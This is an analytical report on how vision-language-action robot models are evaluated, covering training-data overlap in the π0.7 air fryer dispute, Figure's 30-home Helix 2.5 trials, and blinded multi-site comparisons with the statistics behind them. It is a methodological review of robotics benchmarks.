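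Because the coach supplies the plan, a coached score measures the person and the policy together. Ai and colleagues then trained another model on the coach's instructions to take the coach's place, and the robot did roughly as well. Nobody had demonstrated the movements, but the robot's autonomous performance was no longer zero-shot because the system had learned the sequence of steps from coached sessions on the same task.

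Overall, Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% for familiar tasks and 60–80% for unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. Without trial counts, readers can't tell how precise these rates are. An 80% success rate has a Wilson interval of 58–92% after 20 trials and 71–87% after 100.

### The air fryer dispute

When the robot was told only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, it completed part of the task after a few false starts. Coaching made it much more effective. In the web article that presents the model, Ai and colleagues describe a long search of the training data for the source of this ability. They found two of their own episodes, recorded in a home, in which a robot closes an air fryer. They also found episodes in DROID, an open collection of robot demonstrations, that show a single arm of another make. They judged that these episodes look "quite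 different" from what their robot did, and concluded that it had recombined skills from many tasks, much as a language model recombines pieces of text.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this reading. In the DROID clip, the arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task as putting in a sweet potato. On this view, the robot may have repeated an example from its training data, a problem researchers know from language models whose training text contained the test questions.

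The comparison with language models is imperfect because a language model can repeat a memorized answer word for word, but π0.7 could not have replayed the DROID clip. The joint positions of a different arm would have sent its grippers to the wrong places. The clip could have taught it that an air fryer has a drawer that slides out and holds things. Applying this with another robot is a real ability, but a smaller one than working out how to use an unfamiliar appliance.

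Coaching weakens both readings. The clip shows the order of the steps more completely than anything else, but in the successful trials the coach supplied that order. The policy only had to grip a handle, pull, pick up the potato, put it in and push, which is much like working with a kitchen drawer. When the robot had to work out the order itself, it did not finish. The trials therefore support the claim that π0.7 can apply familiar movements to an appliance that is rare in its data, but they give little support to the claim that it can put the whole task together on its own.

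Ai and colleagues reply that remixing known behaviors is the essence of compositional generalization, and that it makes little difference to a user whether a behavior is truly new. That is right for the task in the test, but the difference matters for other appliances. If the robot needs a closely matching episode, it will fail with appliances for which it has none, and users won't know in advance which ones those are. It should cope with most appliances that have a handle and a drawer if it recombines general skills.

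### An experiment to separate the two readings

The developers could settle much of this by removing data and retraining. They would train several versions of the model that differ only in which episodes are missing, then run each on the same air fryer task. The two readings predict different results:

| Episodes removed | If success depends on near-duplicates | If the policy recombines general skills |
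|---|---|---|
| None | high success rate | high success rate |
| The same number of random episodes as there are air fryer episodes | little change | little change |
| All episodes with air fryers | large drop | little change |
| All episodes with drawers, baskets or similar appliances | large drop | large drop |

The testers need to search images as well as labels for episodes to remove, since a clip labeled "put the bottle away" may show an air fryer. They also need to search the first-person video of people and the data used for the subgoal images. They should run every version both with and without coaching, because the clip may mainly contribute the order of the steps. To detect a drop from 80% to 50% with 80% power, they would need about 39 trials per version. Several training runs per version would be better still, since training results vary by chance.

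Ai and colleagues report no such experiment, but they did a cruder one with some of the short new tasks. They trained one model without the fifth of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random fifth. The model that lacked the varied data did much worse. Because both models lost the same amount of data, this confirms that variety helps. It does not settle the air fryer dispute, because rare episodes that resemble a test task are also likely to be in the most varied fifth, so the drop would be expected under either reading. The company trained eight versions of the model from scratch for a separate experiment on laundry data, so the cost of a few more should not be prohibitive.

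### What "unseen" leaves out

Even a perfect search of the robot data would not show that an object is new to the model, because the underlying vision-language network also learned from web data, where objects such as air fryers are common. VLA models are meant to use this earlier training, so this is not a flaw in the test, but the claim should be "no robot demonstrations with this object" instead of "unseen". Results with snack bags and air fryers are a poor guide to how the robot would handle a homemade tool or a part from an old machine, which may be absent from both kinds of data. Tests with unusual wording have the same limitation. When Gemini Robotics follows an instruction in Spanish, it relies mostly on language training that took place before the model controlled a robot.

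Developers can verify that a test is unseen more easily for some kinds of change than for others. They know which robot recorded each episode, so a simple filter can confirm that no UR5e episode has a folding label. No such filter exists for objects and tasks, because the labels don't fully describe what an episode shows. The evidence that the test was unseen is therefore stronger for the shirt-folding result than for the air fryer result, even though both come from the same model.

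Old test sessions are another possible source of overlap. π0.7 learned partly from recordings of earlier models being evaluated, which could have included the generalization tests. Ai and colleagues excluded recordings of all tasks meant to measure generalization. Without such a rule, developers who reuse evaluation data would gradually train their models on tasks that are supposed to be unseen.

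Outsiders cannot check any of this when the dataset is proprietary. The Decoder could object because Physical Intelligence had looked for the closest episodes and published them. A company that did not look, or did not publish what it found, would not have faced this objection, so the lack of a dispute about another model is not evidence that its tests overlapped less with its training data. In simulation, where the demonstrations are often public, researchers can test for memorization directly, as they have done with the LIBERO benchmark.

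These problems affect comparisons between models less. If π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 get the same odd instruction at the same desk and only π0.7 follows it, then π0.7 is better at that task, whatever its training data contained. Its developers can also show that a result is possible, such as a shirt folded by a robot that had no folding demonstrations. The success rate is harder to apply to other objects and tasks, because it depends on how the developers chose the test tasks, and nobody has defined the population of "new tasks" that the French press and the desk fan are meant to represent.

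One remedy that does not require access to the training data is for an outside group to build test appliances with handles and latches that no manufacturer uses, and keep them secret until the day of the trials. Neither the web nor any company's recordings would contain them. The group could make some open like an air fryer and others in ways that no kitchen appliance does. It could then compare how often each model succeeds with each kind.

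## Trials in homes the robot has never entered

In an unfamiliar home, a robot faces new furniture, lighting, floors and objects all at once. These trials take a lot of work, because people have to find the homes, bring the robot and mess up the room again before every attempt. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes in 2025, and Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes in 2026. Both companies had trained their robots on the same tasks elsewhere, so the trials measure how well the robots perform familiar tasks in new places with new objects.

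### π0.5 in mock rooms and real homes

Black and colleagues made most of their measurements in mock rooms, which are imitation kitchens and bedrooms where testers can repeat a trial under the same conditions. They used three mock kitchens and three mock bedrooms, then tested in the kitchens and bedrooms of three real homes. None of these 12 rooms was in the training data.

In the mock rooms, testers usually ran each policy ten times on each of four tasks: putting dishes in the sink, storing an object in a drawer, putting a garment in a laundry basket and making a bed. They used the same objects for every policy in a comparison and alternated between policies. They scored progress instead of completion. In the drawer task, a robot earns one point each for picking up the object, opening the drawer, putting the object in and closing the drawer, so it still gets 75% if it leaves the drawer open.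 In the laundry task, a robot that leaves the garment on the rim of the basket gets two of three points.

The testers then measured every task except bed-making in the real homes, running ten trials for each score. They gave the robot a general instruction such as "place the dishes in the sink," and it had to work out the steps itself. Many of these tasks took two to five minutes. Black and colleagues report that the robot succeeded consistently in all three homes and that its scores in the mock rooms were representative of its scores there. They ran most of their other experiments only in mock rooms, so the relevance of those results to real homes depends on this match. Because the scores measure progress through a task, they don't show how often the robot cleared the whole counter.

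If the robot attempted all three tasks in every home, it made 90 trials, 30 per home. Assuming that outcomes in the same home have a correlation of 0.2, those trials provide about as much information as 13 independent ones, and more trials in the same homes could not raise that figure above 15. The result is good evidence that the robot can do useful work in a home it has never seen, but three homes are too few to predict reliably how well it would do in another.

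Black and colleagues describe some failures caused by features of the homes, such as unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard for the robot to open. They also describe failures that could happen anywhere, such as the robot's arm hiding the spill it was supposed to wipe, or the robot opening and closing a drawer several times while putting things away.

### How many training homes a robot needs

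The mobile robots' training data came from 104 locations. To find out how much this variety contributed, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. All versions used the same number of distinct training examples, so any difference in scores should come from the variety of locations, not the amount of data. To save computing time, all versions shared one pretraining stage, which used data from other robots but none from the mobile ones.

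The average score on the four tasks in the mock rooms generally rose with the number of locations. In a separate test, the robot had to pick one of five objects from a kitchen counter and put it in a drawer or the sink. The testers placed the requested object farther away than the others, so a policy that could not interpret the instruction would pick correctly only about 20% of the time. Scores on this test also rose with the number of locations, and they rose faster for familiar kinds of object than for kinds absent from the training data, such as a funnel or safety goggles.

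Black and colleagues also trained a control version on data from the test rooms. The difference between its score and that of a version trained without such data measures how much being in an unfamiliar room lowers performance. With 104 training locations, the two versions performed about equally well. If they really are equal, the robot's remaining failures on these tasks have causes other than the new rooms, and recording demonstrations in a buyer's home would help little.

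The experiment is too small to establish that the two policies perform equally well. A standard comparison had 40 trials per policy, spread over four locations. If individual trial scores have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points (an assumption), the difference between two 40-trial averages has a margin of error of about 13 points, even before accounting for clustering by location. The control version could therefore be noticeably better or worse than the other policy.

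Two other versions were trained without the varied pretraining, using only mobile-robot data, one from the test rooms and one from the 104 locations. Both did significantly worse, so familiarity with a room did not make up for the missing data from other sources. In the web article that presents the model, Black and colleagues report success rates with one data source removed at a time. In the test with unfamiliar kinds of object, the success rate was 94% for the full model, 74% without web data and 31% without data from stationary robots in other homes. For familiar kinds, the rates were 83%, 82% and 57%. The two tests used different objects and only the one with familiar kinds included a sink task, so the full model's higher score with unfamiliar objects doesn't mean that novelty helped.

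### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

Figure had trained earlier versions of Helix on data from the places where the robots would operate, according to Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026). On September 17, the company's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for Helix 2.5. Figure collected no training data in these homes, where its humanoid robot, Figure 03, had three tasks. The criteria below come from PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, and Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026).

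| Task | What counts as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | all 13 to 15 scattered toys are in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Fold towels | all four towels are in a basket, each folded with its corners within an inch of each other | 3 minutes per towel |
| Make the bed | both pillows and both corners of the duvet are in the top third of the bed, and the duvet is smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

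Figure set these criteria before the trials and gave no partial credit. A trial failed if the robot folded a towel but did not get it into the basket, or if a person had to step in for safety. Before each attempt, people scattered the toys over the floor, sofa and tables, put down the towels without controlling their creases, or rumpled the bedding.

"Zero-shot" here means that the homes and objects were new to the model. Figure fine-tuned its pretrained model separately for each task with data from other places, then used one fixed checkpoint per task in all 30 homes. It did not use results from the homes to choose the checkpoints, so the reported results are not inflated by picking whichever version happened to score best. Because each task had its own checkpoint, the trials did not test whether one policy can tell from an instruction which of the three tasks to do.

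The robot worked with the beds, sofas and folding surfaces it found in each home. Figure had set aside the toys, towels and bedding beforehand, and an AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of them appeared in the data for the three tasks. Towels and toys in general were still not new to the system, because its pretraining data, a collection called Index, consists of videos of people's everyday activities, and people handle towels every day. According to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, contributors record these videos with a phone app and wearable cameras.

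To measure what Index contributed, Figure ran a second policy in the same trials. This baseline started from random weights and learned only from the task data. PyTorchKR copied the counts for both policies from Figure's chart. The last column gives Wilson intervals, which treat all trials as independent.

| Task | Successes without Index | Successes with Index | Interval with Index |
|---|---|---|---|
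| Make the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 59–74% |
| Fold towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54–70% |
| Tidy the living room | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 32–48% |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | 52–61% |

Figure's own text puts the baseline at 9%, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

The number of safety interventions would be more important to know. PyTorchKR and Infobae both report that an intervention counts as a failure, but neither reports how often people intervened. The success rate would be the same whether the pretrained policy's 183 failures were all harmless, such as a toy left under the sofa, or included many trials in which somebody had to stop the robot before it hurt a person or broke something.

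Adcock also posted four hours of video from the homes. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes a clip in which staff scatter objects around a living room. The robot picks them up one by one and puts them in a basket that a person hands it. When it fails to grasp the last object, it tries again from another angle. This takes about a minute and a half, while folding four towels takes more than five minutes. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would fill more than seven hours, so the video can show only some of the 420 trials. Viewers can see how the robot moves and recovers from mistakes, but they can't check the success rate.

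### How precise the 56% is

The interval of 52% to 61% ignores clustering by home, so it is too narrow for a claim about homes in general. If the 420 trials were spread evenly, each home had 14. The correlation between trials in the same home is unknown, so the table shows the corrected result for several assumed values:

| Assumed correlation within a home | Equivalent number of independent trials | 95% interval |
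|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 52–61% |
| 0.2 | 117 | 47–65% |
| 0.5 | 56 | 43–69% |

The value of 0.2 is a moderate assumption, which Figure could replace with a measured value by publishing the number of successes in each home. The even spread is an approximation, since 140 trials of a task don't divide equally among 30 homes. Trials could also be clustered by object. If the same few duvets were reused from home to home, the trials would provide less information about new bedding than the number of homes suggests.

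The 56% average also depends on which tasks were chosen and how long they are. Figure weighted the three tasks equally, but the 40% success rate for tidying is more relevant to a family that mainly wants its toys picked up. Tidying may have the lowest rate simply because it involves the most objects. If the robot had the same, independent chance of success with each toy, that chance would need to be about 94% for it to clear a floor of 14 toys in 40% of trials (0.94^14 ≈ 0.4). By the same reasoning, a 62% success rate for a set of four towels corresponds to 89% per towel. The robot may therefore be more reliable with a toy than with a towel, even though it finishes the towels more often.

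Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because a toy that rolls behind a heavy chair is harder to get than the others and a trial may end early. The calculation still helps compare the two companies' results. Under a rubric like π0.5's, which gives points for each object, the same tidying trials might have produced a progress score above 90%.

### What the pretraining comparison establishes

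According to Infobae, the two policies had the same architecture, task data, training settings and evaluation. Pretraining on Index was the only planned difference, so it is the most plausible explanation for the rise from 8% to 56%. Even if all trials in the same home had ended the same way, so that the 420 trials gave only 30 independent results, the intervals would not overlap (39–72% with pretraining and 3–24% without). A lucky training run might add some points to one policy, but it is unlikely to explain a 48-point gap that appears in all three tasks.

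Infobae and 智东西 both describe the evaluation as blind. The evaluators could probably have guessed which policy was running after a minute or two, because one policy failed more than 90% of the time. But blinding would still have kept them from favoring a policy when they scattered the toys.

The baseline is weak, however, because developers rarely train a household robot from random weights on a few tasks. They usually start from a network that has already learned from web images and text, as Figure did with Helix 02, or from other robots' demonstrations, as Physical Intelligence did with π0.5. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of Index over no pretraining. To find out whether pretraining on videos of people works better than these alternatives, Figure would have to fine-tune a model with each kind of pretraining on the same task data and test them all in the same homes. The shared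 training settings may also have suited the pretrained policy better, since a network that starts from random weights often needs longer training or different settings.

All-or-nothing scoring also makes the ratio between the policies look larger. If the toys are again assumed to be independent, the baseline's 5% success rate for tidying corresponds to success on about 81% of individual toys, compared with 94% for the pretrained policy. The pretrained policy's success rate is eight times as high, while the number of toys left on the floor falls by about two thirds. Both are large improvements, but "six times better", the ratio for all tasks together, would overstate how much better the robot handles a single object.

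Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with the older Helix 02, which had learned from data recorded in the places where Figure evaluated it. 智东西 reports that Helix 2.5 achieved a similar success rate with half as much task data. This resembles the comparison between π0.5 and its control version, and suggests that developers don't need recordings from each new home. The comparison cannot establish why Helix 2.5 needed less task data, because the two models differ in pretraining as well as in the source and amount of their task data.

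Figure also tested whether more human video leads to better policies. It pretrained four models of the same size on different amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest, and fine-tuned them all on the same task data. It then measured their action-prediction loss, which is their error in predicting recorded movements that were not in the training data. The loss fell steadily as the amount of data grew, and Figure predicted the loss for the largest amount in advance with an error of 0.54%. But a model with a lower loss doesn't necessarily finish more chores, because in a real trial a small mistake can put the robot in a position that none of the recordings contain, and later mistakes can build on it. Measuring how many more beds the robot makes with each doubling of the data would require home trials of all four models.

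### Which homes the results represent

A confidence interval for homes assumes that the testers drew them at random from some population. Adcock announced that Figure rented the homes, but did not say how the company chose them. Rental homes in one of the richest regions of the United States may have wider rooms, newer furniture and fewer belongings than the average home. The company may also have looked for places where a 173-centimeter humanoid can walk around a bed. These choices would be reasonable for a first trial, but the 56% might then not hold for other kinds of homes.

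If homes like those 30 made up 40% of a country's housing, and the robot succeeded in only 30% of trials in all other homes, its national success rate would be about 41%, below every interval in the table above.

The more homes a trial includes, the more likely testers are to come across an unusual feature. If one home in ten has a type of bed that the robot can't handle, a random sample of three homes will contain no such bed 73% of the time, while a sample of 30 will miss it only 4% of the time. This is the main advantage of Figure's trial over the π0.5 trial and the instruction tests of π0.7, which took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms. The advantage holds only if the homes are chosen at random, because a company that avoids homes with narrow bedrooms won't find out what happens in them, however many homes it rents.

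Homes in other regions differ in ways that affect these tasks. Figure's criterion for a made bed assumes two pillows and a duvet, so it does not apply to a futon rolled up in the morning or to blankets tucked under the mattress. Testers would need new criteria for such homes and might need new demonstrations, in which case the trial would measure performance on a different task.

The people in a home are another source of variation. An owner moves things while the robot is working, leaves a glass of water among the toys or walks in with a baby. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists children, pets, stairs, fragile items and hot appliances among the things a product for daily use would have to handle. Figure's success criteria cover toys, towels and bedding, so a high score on them is not evidence that the robot can do the same work when a dog takes the toys. Market Business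 News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes Figure's caution that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

The trials also don't cover chores the robot wasn't trained to do. Helix 2.5 needed separate task data for toys, towels and beds, and the result doesn't include a success rate for loading a washing machine in the same 30 homes.

A more representative trial would start with a list of addresses or volunteers that represents the intended customers. The testers would draw homes from it at random, perhaps with fixed numbers of apartments, houses and homes with children, and record every refusal and every home they rejected. Counting the rejected homes can change the result considerably. If a company visits 40 homes, rejects ten because the robot can't get through the rooms, and then succeeds in 56% of trials in the other 30, the success rate for all 40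 is 42% when the rejected homes count as failures.

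## Independent comparisons on physical robots

Four studies compare policies on physical robots under rules that limit how much the testers' preferences can affect the results. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) tested versions of a model from their own employer, the Toyota Research Institute, in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared four publicly available policies from other developers. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) and *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), evaluators at many sites made up their own tasks.

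None of the four comparisons is fully independent, so precautions against bias matter in all of them. Arkhangelskiy works at the company Positronic Robotics. Three RoboArena authors (Pertsch, Finn and Levine) helped develop the strongest policy in their comparison. Several RoboColosseum authors, including Duan and Fox, helped develop MolmoAct2, one of the models they compared.

### Blinding, random order and matched starting states

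In a blinded test, the evaluator does not know which policy is running. In RoboArena, a central server picks two policies and gives the evaluator only the network addresses of the computers that run them. In PhAIL, a scheduler picks the next model at random, and the operator can intervene only to stop the robot for safety.

Blinding is never perfect, because an experienced evaluator may recognize a policy by how it moves. Arkhangelskiy concedes that this applies to the reviewer who marked up PhAIL's videos, who could see how smoothly each policy moved and how it grasped. The effect on the results is limited because the blinded operator supplied the number of successes, and the reviewer mainly decided when each one occurred.

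Barreiros and colleagues divided their trials into bundles to keep fading daylight and other gradual changes from affecting one policy more than another. In each bundle, the evaluator ran every policy once from the same starting state, in random order, before moving on to the next bundle. To restore the starting state between trials, the evaluator viewed the live camera image overlaid on an image of the intended scene and moved the objects until the two matched.

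In PhAIL's tests, a robot had to move items from one bin to another, and Arkhangelskiy varied where the outside camera and the destination bin stood. Whether NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 or π0.5 did better depended on that arrangement. With the camera and bin on the same side of the table, the completion rate was 57.8% for GR00T and 51.1% for π0.5. With them on opposite sides, where one bin partly hid the other from the camera, the rates fell to 35.6% for GR00T and 45.0% for π0.5. Arkhangelskiy did not reproduce the exact position of every item for each policy, but each policy had similar numbers of trials in both arrangements.

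Blinded evaluators still make mistakes. In the Toyota study, a separate group of reviewers rescored about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-robot trials, including some from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the original evaluators about success in 2.3% of cases and about individual rubric questions in 6.25%. Errors of this size could matter when two policies differ by two or three points, but would not explain a difference of 20.

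### The benefit of pretraining

Barreiros and colleagues tested whether training on many tasks makes a policy better at a particular one. Their "large behavior model" takes camera images and an instruction and outputs actions for two arms at a table, so it fits the definition of a VLA model, though its language component is small. They pretrained it on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including demonstrations of more than 500 tasks of their own, and fine-tuned it for individual tasks. They then compared the fine-tuned models with policies of the same design trained only on the task in question.

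The researchers ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on the real robot and about 200 times in simulation, for a total of 1,800 real and more than 47,000 simulated trials. They compared success rates with a sequential test and applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of policies compared on each task. The table shows the number of tasks on which the fine-tuned model was significantly better than the single-task policy.

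| Tasks | Conditions | Better by success rate | Better by progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data, real robot | as in training | 2 of 3 | – |
| In the pretraining data, real robot | another robot station or new objects | 2 of 5 | – |
| In the pretraining data, simulated | as in training | 3 of 16 | – |
| In the pretraining data, simulated | new lighting, textures and camera positions | 10 of 16 | – |
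| New long tasks, real robot | as in training | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| New long tasks, simulated | as in training | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| New long tasks, simulated | new lighting, textures and camera positions | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The clearest result is that the fine-tuned model beat the model without pretraining on 3 of 16 simulated tasks under the original conditions and on 10 when the conditions changed. Pretraining helped most where the scene no longer looked like the demonstrations, as developers hope it will. When the researchers pooled the tasks, the fine-tuned model was better in every condition.

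Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. In a task that involved setting a breakfast table, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 15% of the 229 demonstrations (about 34) got further than a single-task policy trained on all of them. In their web article about the study, Barreiros and colleagues say that pretraining reduced the demonstrations needed for new tasks in demanding conditions by a factor of three to five.

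Without fine-tuning, however, the pretrained model was significantly worse than the single-task policies in three of eight comparisons on the real robot, and the other five were inconclusive. The researchers suspect that the model's poor language understanding is part of the reason. Even after fine-tuning, the robot never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 trials of a simulated task that involved turning a cup upside down.

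The researchers designed the study to compare policies, so its success rates are not estimates of reliability. They aimed for tasks on which policies would succeed about half the time, because differences are easiest to detect at that rate, and avoided changes in conditions that would have made most trials fail. After the trials, they found an error in their code that had rescaled some of the pretraining data with another dataset's values. They corrected the error but repeated only a small simulated part of the study. In that repeat, the model without fine-tuning did about as well as before in familiar conditions and better in changed ones, so the study may understate the benefit of pretraining. The team has published the outcome of each trial in a dataset of the same title (2026), so other researchers can check the statistics.

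### Measuring speed as well as success

If the time limit is 30 seconds, a success rate does not distinguish a robot that takes five seconds from one that takes 29. Arkhangelskiy instead recorded how long the robot took to move each wooden spoon, towel, pair of scissors or battery. All four policies had been fine-tuned on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours, from the same robot station, so the comparison tests them on a familiar task and setting. The analysis covers about 600 trials with the policies and 396 with a person controlling the same robot remotely.

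The results form a time-to-success curve, F(t), the share of items that the robot has moved within t seconds. If it loses an item outside the workspace, the time for that item is infinite, so the curve levels off below 100%. If the trial runs out of time while the robot is still working, the analysis uses only the fact that the item took longer than that. The average time per item, with a cap of 240 seconds, is the area above the curve:

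average time = ∫₀²⁴⁰ (1 − F(t)) dt.

Human-relative throughput is the person's average time divided by the policy's, calculated for each kind of item and then averaged.

| | Average time per item | Human-relative throughput (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Person steering the robot | 10.5 s | 100% |
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | 13.8% (12.2–15.7%) |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% (12.0–15.2%) |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% (9.2–13.2%) |
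| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% (5.7–7.5%) |

The best policies were about seven times slower than a person using the same arm and gripper. The gap might be wider if the person worked by hand. This figure reflects failures as well as slow movement, because each lost item counts as 240 seconds. If a policy moved 90% of items in 20 seconds each and lost the rest, its average would be 42 seconds per item.

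The study could not distinguish π0.5 from GR00T with about 35 trials per policy for each kind of item, although the papers Arkhangelskiy surveyed typically used only 10 to 20 per condition. The main test measures the largest vertical gap between two curves for each kind of item and averages these gaps. It needed 25 to 30 trials per kind of item to detect that ACT differed from the two leaders. Comparing success rates at 30 or 60 seconds did not detect this difference with the same number of trials. Arkhangelskiy estimates that about 45 trials would be enough to distinguish π0.5 from GR00T.

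Which policy led also depends on the measure. GR00T moved the most items within 30 seconds (51%), and π0.5 had the highest human-relative throughput. ACT was the most likely to beat the person's time on an item (13.4%), but it fell behind on the slower items. A warehouse that needs a steady flow of items might reasonably choose a different policy from one that can send a worker to pick up dropped items.

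PhAIL reports inconsistent rates of safety stops. The main results give 18.6% of trials for SmolVLA and 2.0% for ACT, while an appendix gives 12.2% and 0%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but SmolVLA had the highest rate in both versions.

### How preferences become a ranking

PhAIL used one station and one kind of task. A policy meant for many places and tasks needs a broader test, but reproducing the same setup at many sites is impractical. Atreya and colleagues therefore required the same conditions only within each pair of trials. An evaluator at one of seven institutions arranged a scene, wrote an instruction, ran two unnamed policies one after the other, and recorded which was better. The next pair could involve a different table, object and task. All the sites used the same type of Franka arm, and the study produced 612 comparisons among seven policies.

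The Bradley-Terry model turns such preferences into a ranking. It gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

A computer then finds the abilities that make the recorded preferences most likely. A policy whose ability is one unit higher than its opponent's should win 73% of comparisons. If policy A is one unit above policy B, and B is one unit above policy C, A should beat C 88% of the time, even if no evaluator has compared them.

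The formula ignores the task, but when two policies both fail at a very hard task or both succeed at a very easy one, the comparison gives little evidence about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added several levels of task difficulty, estimated from the preferences, and allowed each policy to be unusually good or bad at a given level.

To check the rankings, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials, and used the ranking by average progress as the reference. The rankings from pairwise comparisons matched this reference better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. But the check favors the pairwise method, because its comparisons used the same tasks as the reference and supplied 1,224 of the 4,284 trials, while the conventional test used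 different tasks.

Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score but preferred the one that moved more quickly or confidently. These preferences may be useful information, but they allow a policy to rise in the ranking without finishing more tasks.

### New tasks at 124 sites

RoboColosseum extends this approach to several types of robot. Between September 17 and October 28, 2026, paid operators tested five VLA models and three general-purpose AI models in offices, libraries, parks, dormitories, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. In the Open Track, they made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, each with its own task. The VLA models had been trained on data from the type of robot they controlled, but received no demonstrations of the task. For each comparison, an operator ran two models from the same starting state and recorded whether each succeeded,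 how far each got, which was better, and how difficult the task seemed on a scale from 1 to 10.

Nguyen and colleagues ranked the systems with the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for intelligence and attainment tests. The probability that policy p succeeds at task t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_p − β_t)),

where θ_p is the policy's ability and β_t the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the policy succeeds half the time. If the task is two units harder, it succeeds 12% of the time. Unlike a simple preference, this method distinguishes two failures from two successes, since two failures suggest that the task is hard. Two trials say little about a task's difficulty, though, so the model starts from the evaluator's rating and adjusts it according to the results.

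Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories: picking and placing, stacking and arranging, opening and closing, reorienting, handling soft materials, and using tools or controls. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its trials in any category. The success rate across all systems fell from 30.7% on tasks with a difficulty rating of 1 to 4 to 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. Average progress fell from 56.6% to 3.5%, so most attempts at the hardest tasks failed near the beginning.

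Success rates probably do fall as tasks get harder, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Evaluators rated difficulty when they recorded the results, so someone who had just watched two robots fail may have rated the task as harder. The mix of robots and kinds of task may also have differed between difficulty levels. The low overall success rates don't depend on these ratings.

MolmoAct2 did best among the five VLA models in all six categories but was still unreliable, with success rates between 6% and 13%. Its expected score against an average system was between 58% and 77%, counting a tie as half a win.

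Rankings from different sites agreed fairly well for two types of robot. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. For the Franka arm and the two-armed Bimanual-YAM, about 85% of pairs of systems were in the same order in both halves. For the SO-101, an inexpensive single arm, only 59% were, compared with the 50% expected from random rankings, so an SO-101 ranking from one group of sites is a poor guide to the ranking from another.

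### Results after 100 demonstrations

The VLA models did much better when the testers trained them on the task. In the Fine-tune Track, the testers trained each model on the same 100 demonstrations of a task and then ran 25 trials. The track had five tasks for each of four robots, including the Unitree G1 humanoid. The table shows average success rates.

| Model | SO-101 | Franka | Bimanual-YAM | G1 humanoid |
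|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 78% | 84% | 94% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 82% | 42% | 20% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59% | 54% | 50% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40% | 16% | 75% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 37% | 41% | 30% | 0% |

In the Fine-tune Track, π0.5 succeeded in 84% of trials on the Franka arm and ranked first. In the Open Track, it ranked last among the five VLA models on the same type of arm. The demonstrations for the Fine-tune Track were collected at the test site on the robot used in the test, so the 84% shows how well π0.5 can learn a task on site. The Fine-tune Track tasks were also short, such as closing a laptop or putting a mug on a coaster, with time limits of 20 to 30 seconds. Because the two tracks used different tasks and starting checkpoints, the difference between the results does not measure the effect of the demonstrations alone.

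The averages combine very different results on individual tasks. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every trial but never got a marker into a pen holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer far enough but succeeded with the marker in 88% of trials. It also got a laptop lid nearly shut in 24 of 25 trials but fully closed it in only seven. A buyer could not predict from a model's performance on one of these tasks how it would do on another, even with the same robot and number of demonstrations.

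No model completed any task on the humanoid. Average progress, scored by the steps in each task's rubric, was between 13% and 23%. The rubric for carrying a box to a table has seven steps, and the first two are walking forward and squatting down, so a robot can score 29% without touching the box.

Nguyen and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings on the four robots agree. W is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when every model has the same average rank. Its formula is W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), where m is the number of rankings, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. Ranked by progress score, the five models have rank totals of 8, 11, 11, 14 and 16 across the four robots, so S is 38 and W is 0.24.

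This is very weak agreement, since four random rankings would have an average W of 0.25. The humanoid strongly affects the result, because all the models fail on it and differ only in how. Without the humanoid, W rises to 0.51, compared with an average of 0.33 for three random rankings, but five models are too few to rule out chance. Each robot also had its own tasks and sites, so the result does not show that the robots themselves cause the differences. It is still good evidence against relying on a ranking from another robot and its tasks.

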